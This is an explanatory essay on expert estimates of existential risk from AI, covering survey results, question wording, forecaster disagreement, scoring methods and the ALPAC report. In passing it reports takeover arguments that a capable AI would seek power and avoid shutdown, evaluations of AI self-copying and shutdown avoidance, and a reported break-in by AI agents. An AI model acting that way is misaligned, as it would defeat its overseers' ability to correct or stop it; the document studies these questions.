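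Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a researcher in Coxon's position would have a 6% chance of resigning in alarm if the danger is real and a 4% chance if it isn't, since bad arguments can also alarm people. The resignation multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 1.5, which raises her estimate from 10% to about 14%. The increase would be larger if she thought insiders could tell real danger from false alarms much more reliably. But she would need other evidence of their reliability, and no insider has a scored record of predicting catastrophes.

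Further warnings add less evidence than they would if they were independent. Colleagues read the same internal reports and discuss them with one another, so ten alarmed members of one team may all be reacting to a single result. Safety staff, like AGI researchers, may also have chosen their field because of what they already believed. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented among them. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12.

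Outsiders can learn more when insiders describe what they have seen than when they report only a feeling that catastrophe is near. METR or another evaluator can check a claim that an unreleased model passed a certain test, or that agents broke out of a certain system, but outsiders can check only whether an insider is sincere about a feeling.

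## How large do experts say the existential risk is, and why do they differ?

Estimates of the existential risk from AI range from about 0.1% among sceptical forecasters to 25% among people who lead work on AI safety, and a few individuals give much higher figures. Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, as some concern extinction within ten years while others include any permanent loss of human power. The rest comes from who answers and from disagreement about how fast AI could change the world.

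AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the risk in several ways. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that somebody builds HLMI and estimate how likely its long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions. In the table, "disempowerment" is short for AI Impacts' phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

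| Who answered | When | Event | Period | Median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 5% (16.2%) |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 10% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
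| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | HLMI, once built, has "extremely bad" effects | long run | 5% (9%) |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 10% (18.3%) |
| AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI causes extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 11 concerned debaters | May 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | 20% |
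| 11 sceptical debaters | May 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | by 2100 | 25% (34%) |
| Experts (monthly panel) | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters (monthly panel) | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 2.4% |
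| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI causes extinction | ten years | over 10% |

Yudkowsky and Soares attach no percentage to their warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

### Extinction, loss of power and smaller catastrophes

Only the figures from the tournament, Hinton and Hubinger are for extinction alone. The AI Impacts surveys and the February 2026 poll also count a permanent loss of human power, which might not kill anybody. People often leave this out when they repeat the numbers. For example, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the AI Impacts median as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all".

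Nobody can tell from the AI Impacts answers how much of that 10% is extinction. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that extinction would be about 25% likely if AI took over. If the respondents agreed with him and were thinking only of takeovers, their 10% would include a 2.5% chance of extinction.

Respondents also interpret "disempowerment" differently. One person polled in February 2026 wouldn't call a future disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if people as they exist today were gone. Another asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

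The debaters in the table answered a narrower question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined unrecoverable collapse as a million years in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Permanent AI rule over a large and prosperous population would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts survey but not as a catastrophe in the debate.

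Some experts also give a 10% chance to much milder events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. NDTV reports this 10% right after Hinton's and rightly presents it as less alarming.

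Whether experts or superforecasters see more risk also depends on the severity of the event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters clearly don't think AI is harmless. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the medians by 2050 were 2% for experts and 0.88% for superforecasters, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*.

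### Ten years or a century

A percentage risk means little without a time period. Hinton's 10% covers a single decade, and if the risk were the same in every decade, it would add up to about 54% by 2100. A 5% chance over 100 years, spread evenly, is only about 0.5% per decade. Neither calculation is realistic, because people who fear AI mostly expect the danger to be greatest when AI overtakes people. Hubinger gave his estimate for "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reports.

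Risk estimates also depend on how fast forecasters expect AI to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine slow progress, with AI as a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of the 10%-of-humanity catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. This suggests that forecasters who disagree about timelines will often disagree about risk too.

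Yet AI Impacts' respondents didn't become more worried when they predicted earlier dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the median chance they gave of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The institute's panellists may have given such different numbers partly because the question drew their attention to the pace of progress.

### Wording and averages

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or disempowerment. It was 10% for the chance that people lose control of AI and this causes extinction or disempowerment. These medians are inconsistent, because the narrower outcome is one way the broader one could happen and so can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions.

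The means are also inconsistent. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9% in the long-run question, but the mean for the general question was 16.2%. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because "extremely bad" outcomes should cover everything in the general question and respondents could assume that HLMI would exist. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes in the long-run question, from extremely good to extremely bad, whereas the general question included only the catastrophe.

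*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. A few high answers can pull the mean well above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median describes the typical respondent better, but it would still be 5% if the tenth person had said 6%.

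The median can also exaggerate a change. It doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three direct questions, about 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in 2023, and Portfolio.hu reports that 51% did in 2024. Many people answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median doubled when the share answering at least 10% rose by a few percentage points to just over half.

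Averaging is harder still when two camps are far apart, because the result depends heavily on the formula. The simple average of the sceptical debaters' 0.12% and the concerned debaters' 20% is about 10%. Converting both to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, produces 1.7%, about a sixth of the simple average.

### Who answers

In March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analysed answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was already in the 40–60% band, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023.

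Apart from any effect of self-selection, the wording of the question probably raised the answers. Kestin and Soares took it from AI Impacts, but told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Another of their questions is better evidence of self-selection because earlier polls used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in 2024, and 70% of American voters in 2023. Opinion may have shifted since then, but most of the difference from the undergraduates is probably due to who chooses to attend a talk with that title.

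After the event, which lasted about an hour, the median moved to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study. People who have just heard an argument may also feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll.

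The 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026 were attending a summit on existential risk, so most had probably decided long before that the risk was worth devoting their careers to. Even so, the middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 50%. In the 2022 tournament, specialists in existential risk gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 4.75%, AI experts 3%, and experts on nuclear and biological risks 2%. These groups' margins of error overlap so much that their order may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' lower figure of 0.38%.

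Selection can also lower estimates. People who think AI is very dangerous may decide not to build it, which would leave AI research to those who are less worried. Some experts won't give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and said the evidence was very weak, and a third group, which a median would leave out, thought too little was known to estimate it.

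The October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers gave a result close to AI Impacts'. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In 2023, 41% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The events differ, but the two polls at least suggest that this level of concern isn't peculiar to AI Impacts' sample.

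### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

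Neither side changed its estimate much. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since both groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

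The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median member of the concerned group 88%. Their estimates were also much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, such as AI halving the population or making life miserable for most people. The sceptics put the chance of at least one such outcome at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Many sceptics also found their own estimates of the risk by 2100 worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

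### Reasons for low and high estimates

The two groups' largest disagreement was about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, and they think there are limits on how fast AI can progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both claims. In the project's forecasts, AI speeds up its own development, which would leave much less time to adapt.

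The debaters also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The worried side argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system has a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. If its goals differ even slightly from what people want, they say, anyone who tries to correct it becomes an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they can't inspect a system's plans.

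Many AI researchers take part of this argument seriously. In the 2023 survey, 54% thought that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning, that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely of eleven traits for some leading AI systems to have in 2043. Another reason for optimism, raised by Kestin at Harvard, is that language models learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. That would help with misunderstood instructions, but a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

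Experts also disagree about whether AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Sceptics think this would remain difficult because extinction requires killing every last person. One optimist on the 2026 panel thought the most plausible routes to mass death involve human decisions, with AI playing at most a supporting role. Hinton responds to such doubts by listing methods AI could use, including persuasion, cyberattacks and engineered viruses. These could kill a great many people, but that doesn't show they would leave no survivors. Extinction is easier to believe if AI has already taken control and has plenty of time.

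Sceptics also expect people to react. Some of the 2026 panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control even if its goals don't match theirs. Those who are more worried argue that people readily give control away. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, such as whom to kill in a war. There is some evidence that governments will act. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but only after the company had released them.

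Some experts who give low estimates of extinction risk still worry about other dangers from AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown, and considers centralised control of AI the greatest danger because AI will determine what information people see. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9% of researchers named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

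More fundamentally, the two groups start from different comparisons. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that forecasters should start from base rates and that, because humanity has never gone extinct, any estimate should start at zero. But a forecaster who starts at exactly zero can never raise the estimate, whatever evidence arrives. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament gave exactly zero. Starting from a very small number avoids this problem and keeps most of the argument's force. The concerned group compares AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. On most continents, many of the large mammals died out after people arrived.

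The groups also differ in how far they trust long chains of reasoning. Suppose the case for catastrophe has five steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 3%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%. Sceptics doubt that anyone can judge such steps well enough to tell these cases apart, so they give the argument little weight.

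### What would change their minds

The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations rather than theory. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about economic effects and most measures of AI capability were even less useful. So the 2030 results may show who predicted AI progress better but leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved.

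In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, although it didn't show that AI could survive on its own and resist being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished answering on 10 June, so its superforecasters' 2.4% estimate came before the attack and doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

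## Can an estimate of existential risk be tested?

A government can't wait to see whether a forecast of a 10% risk of extinction from AI was right, so it needs some other reason to believe the number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such reason exists, because past cases, theory, and a forecaster's own record of accurate forecasts all fail to support an estimate of extinction by AI. They don't object to such estimates as an academic exercise but think governments shouldn't act on them.

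### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015, but a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this approach for geopolitics. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction by AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That is slightly too strong, since the fate of many large mammals after people arrived suggests that a more capable species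 can be dangerous, although we can't derive a percentage from it.

A theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable relationship for AI. Some models estimate how much computing AGI needs by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AGI.

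Even plenty of data may not be enough to estimate extinction risk reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a power law. Extrapolating to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction within 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

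That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement as a basis for the estimate. People trust a weather forecaster whose forecasts have usually been right, even without seeing the reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster could have such a record for extinction, partly because mistakes about very unlikely events barely change a forecaster's score.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk?

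Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F, the better forecaster, would outscore G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect the systematic exaggeration of small risks.

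These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's score depends heavily on which events happen to occur, and that luck affects the scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out.

The number of shared questions needed is roughly

*n* = 2.7 × (variance of the score difference) / (average score difference)²

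where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. Call G's floor ε, so ε = 0.01. The two scores differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε. If the event then happens, F's logarithmic score minus G's is ln(*p*/ε), which is negative, because G gave the event a higher chance. If it doesn't happen, F gains about ε − *p*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities and adding up over all values of *p* from 0 to ε gives

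average ≈ −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4 = 0.000025

The variance comes almost entirely from the rare cases in which the event happens, and it also works out at about ε²/4. So

*n* ≈ 2.7 × 0.000025 / 0.000025² = 2.7 × 40,000 = 108,000

With the Brier score, the average difference is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so *n* is about 2.7 × 3/ε², or 81,000. The required *n* falls from a hundred million or a trillion to roughly a hundred thousand under either rule.

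The number of questions needed falls further if the questions are well chosen. Only about 1,080 of those 108,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help distinguish F from G. A tournament of only these rare events would need about 1,100 questions, but the formula is rough here because only about five of the events would happen.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who says 1% with one who says one in a million. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The second forecaster would consider that result almost certain. In principle, a few hundred rare events would therefore give a good idea of which forecaster was right.

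Their conclusion mostly holds in practice. Nobody has several hundred independent cases that resemble an AI takeover, and the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions on all subjects. A forecaster could also be excellent at judging rare events in insurance or aviation and still be hopeless at judging the risk of an AI takeover. The main obstacle is therefore the shortage of relevant cases, which a better scoring rule wouldn't fix.

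Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score pushes estimates upwards, because the penalty is unlimited for saying 0% about something that happens. They think a person who is unsure will sensibly report the higher end of their range but, as one of their footnotes explains, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%. That is far above 0.01%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the chance of catastrophe given what that person knows.

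Some scholars would penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because they consider underestimates more dangerous. Karger and colleagues reject this in their 2022 report on judging existential risk. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other.

### What an unreliable number is good for

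A Metaculus employee who had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they attach numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, and readers will interpret the word very differently. Numbers let people see how much they disagree, track how opinion changes, and find out later who was consistently surprised by AI's progress.

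Numerical estimates can also expose bad reasoning. The reply describes two hypothetical people, one who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives an 80% chance. After they learn that such an attack has happened, the first person's estimate of extinction risk rises to one in a thousand, while the second's rises only to 10.2%.

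The first of those changes is impossible. The rules of probability require

risk after the event ≤ risk before / probability given to the event

so an attack with a 1% chance can multiply the first person's estimate by at most 100, to one in 10,000. Someone who had said only that the risk was "very low" and then "a bit higher" would have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. This supports stating probabilities, but it shows only that numbers can reveal inconsistency. Two people can be perfectly consistent and still differ by a factor of 100,000.

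Doubt about the estimates doesn't imply that the risk is low. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies would raise it. They consider underestimates beyond the essay's scope because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That argument concerns who has to justify a policy, and it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

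Another reader raised a problem that better data would not solve. An estimate of asteroid risk can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. It is unclear what the equivalent assumption would be for AI, because AI exists only if people build it, and companies already make their systems more controllable, partly because customers want products that work. One forecaster may assume that governments step in after the first serious accident while another assumes they don't, and both will report their result as the risk of extinction.

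### Why estimates spread so widely

titotal thinks the uncertainty is so large that the estimates confuse more than they inform. One of the eight reasons is that a probability has no natural limits. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is far below 20 billion and well above 10,000. Nothing similar stops a person from being wrong about extinction by a factor of a million.

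The form of the question may also anchor people's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for estimates as percentages, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%.

In a follow-up, the institute first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two answers must be far off.

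An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter.

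Trying to be modest can also inflate an estimate. For example, titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer 700 times too high. People may also underestimate a risk because they avoid frightening information or assume that the future will resemble the present. Forecasters can't correct for these biases in estimates of AI risk because nobody can measure their size.

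### Multiplying uncertain steps

Some forecasters estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. This method is the nearest thing to a theory of AI risk, and it shows which step people disagree about. But small errors at each step also multiply, and the median result can be far below the mean.

If each step in a chain has either a 10% or a 90% chance, and both values are equally plausible, the average for one step is 50%. With two steps, the product is 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 1% a quarter of the time. The median is 9% but the mean is 25%, and the mean becomes a larger multiple of the median as the chain gets longer.

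| Steps | Median (independent steps) | Mean (independent steps) | Mean (all steps high or all low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 1.6% | 27% |

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, applies this idea to a six-step model adapted from one Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average probabilities for the steps ranged from 57% for a misaligned AI gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently to 97% for strong incentives to build and use AGI. Multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, about one in 20 was 50% or more, and their geometric mean was 1.6%.

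The essay presents 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk, which is a mistake if the estimate is meant to be the chance of catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which of the simulated worlds is the real one should use the simple average, which stays close to 18.7% when the answers for each step are drawn independently. The simulations do show that this average can come from many fairly safe worlds and a few very dangerous ones. That would matter to a funder because it makes it more valuable to find out which kind of world we live in.

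The essay also says that its own method fails if the steps are correlated. They probably are, since if AI is hard to align, it may also be hard to contain. In the table, the mean for six steps is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they rise and fall together. By titotal's account, Nate Silver made this kind of mistake in 2015 when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also likely to survive the later ones.

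A multi-step model can't validate an estimate whose inputs are opinions, but it is more useful for locating disagreements. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave the disempowerment step a probability of 76%, compared with 57% for the whole sample, and this step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two overall estimates. Experiments on whether people can contain a misbehaving system would provide direct evidence about this step.

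### Using short-run accuracy

If the best near-term forecasters also agreed about extinction, that would be a reason to listen to them. The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to check, comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

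Neither worried participants nor sceptics can use this result to claim that good forecasters tend to agree with them. It doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant, though, because 38 questions are a small sample and many concerned subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. The 2030 questions will show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about the long run. Even a strong correlation between accuracy and those views wouldn't show that forecasting skill extends to extinction.

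### Scoring forecasters against each other

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. This method splits skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The organisers can pay out within days.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. People randomly assigned to use it were as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group that wasn't rewarded for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, and the researchers thought the resulting ranking looked sensible in hindsight.

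The method works only if careful thought leads people to the same answer. Imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster would gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out the first two outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one person always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The last assumption looks doubtful for extinction by AI, since participants in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of debate.

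Another problem is that a forecaster gains nothing from using evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that they all miss it. But the most relevant evidence about AI may be inside a company. If each person has only a 0.1% chance of knowing it, the whole team will miss it 95% of the time, so an insider who wants the prize should ignore it.

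Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 2022 medians are now public, so future participants can start from them and adjust slightly. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may not show that better judges see less risk, because people often assume that others think as they do, and anyone whose own estimate was close to the group's median would have predicted that median well without special insight. Karger and colleagues call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend treating them with caution.

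### Looking for earlier disagreements

A better test would be an event in the next few years that people who see a high risk expect and people who see a low risk don't. Karger and colleagues (2022) suggest choosing several warning signs that are each closely linked to the long-run danger but not to one another, so that each adds new information. For extinction, however, experts have to guess how close those links are, because there are no past cases to measure them from.

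People with opposing views also seem to agree about much of the near future. The tournament's most and least worried participants gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the later debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, the answer to even one of the best questions would probably narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. Testing intermediate predictions can therefore discredit particular arguments, such as a claim that AI systems will never resist being shut down, long before it settles the overall risk.

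### Why survival so far says little

Humanity's survival is weak evidence that AI is safe, because the systems people worry about don't exist yet. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone and someone who thinks it would be harmless both expected people to be alive in 2026. Similarly, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe only today's technology.

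Even if the danger had already begun, survival would reveal the size of the risk only slowly. For example, a reader might think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per decade. After one decade of survival, her confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Her confidence would take about 280 years of survival to fall below 5%.

There is also a selection effect, since only people in a world that survived can count the years without extinction. They will find an unbroken record whether their survival was likely or unlikely. Smaller disasters and near misses don't have this problem, because people live to record them. An incident in which AI agents escape their controls can therefore be better evidence about the danger than another year without extinction.

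## How do these predictions change what researchers, funders and governments do?

Governments have acted on predictions about AI since the 1950s, and historians have traced some of the results. Two sceptical reviews helped to end funding for machine translation in the United States and for basic AI research in Britain, and a warning about Japan later helped to restore funding. Historians disagree about how much difference each prediction made, because officials also had other reasons for their decisions.

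### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of chosen Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might be translating in several important fields within three to five years. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA supported machine translation research for about a decade.

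In 1964 the US government agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results of the research. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had responded to Minsky's bet in 1961 by asking whether he would live long enough to see the outcome. Two other members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. In 1966 the committee reported "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", as Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*.

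The committee based this view mainly on an experiment in which one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, evaluated human and machine translations. Unedited machine output was mostly decipherable, but slow to read and sometimes misleading or wrong. The committee also compared costs, assuming from Carroll's results that people took twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation. The machine saved the cost of a translator once, but every reader lost time, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Editing the output didn't help much. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, while outside contractors took at least 65. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

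The committee said the government had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received only $12–13 million of this, because the total included other linguistic research and probably much computer equipment. He writes that the committee's report stopped substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that researchers kept quiet about any interest in it for years afterwards.

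He also thinks people can exaggerate the report's impact. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Two other universities carried on into the 1970s. The report therefore seems to have hastened a decline that had already begun. It also had a larger effect than Pierce intended, since he had asked the government to fund research on computers and language on a reasonably large scale.

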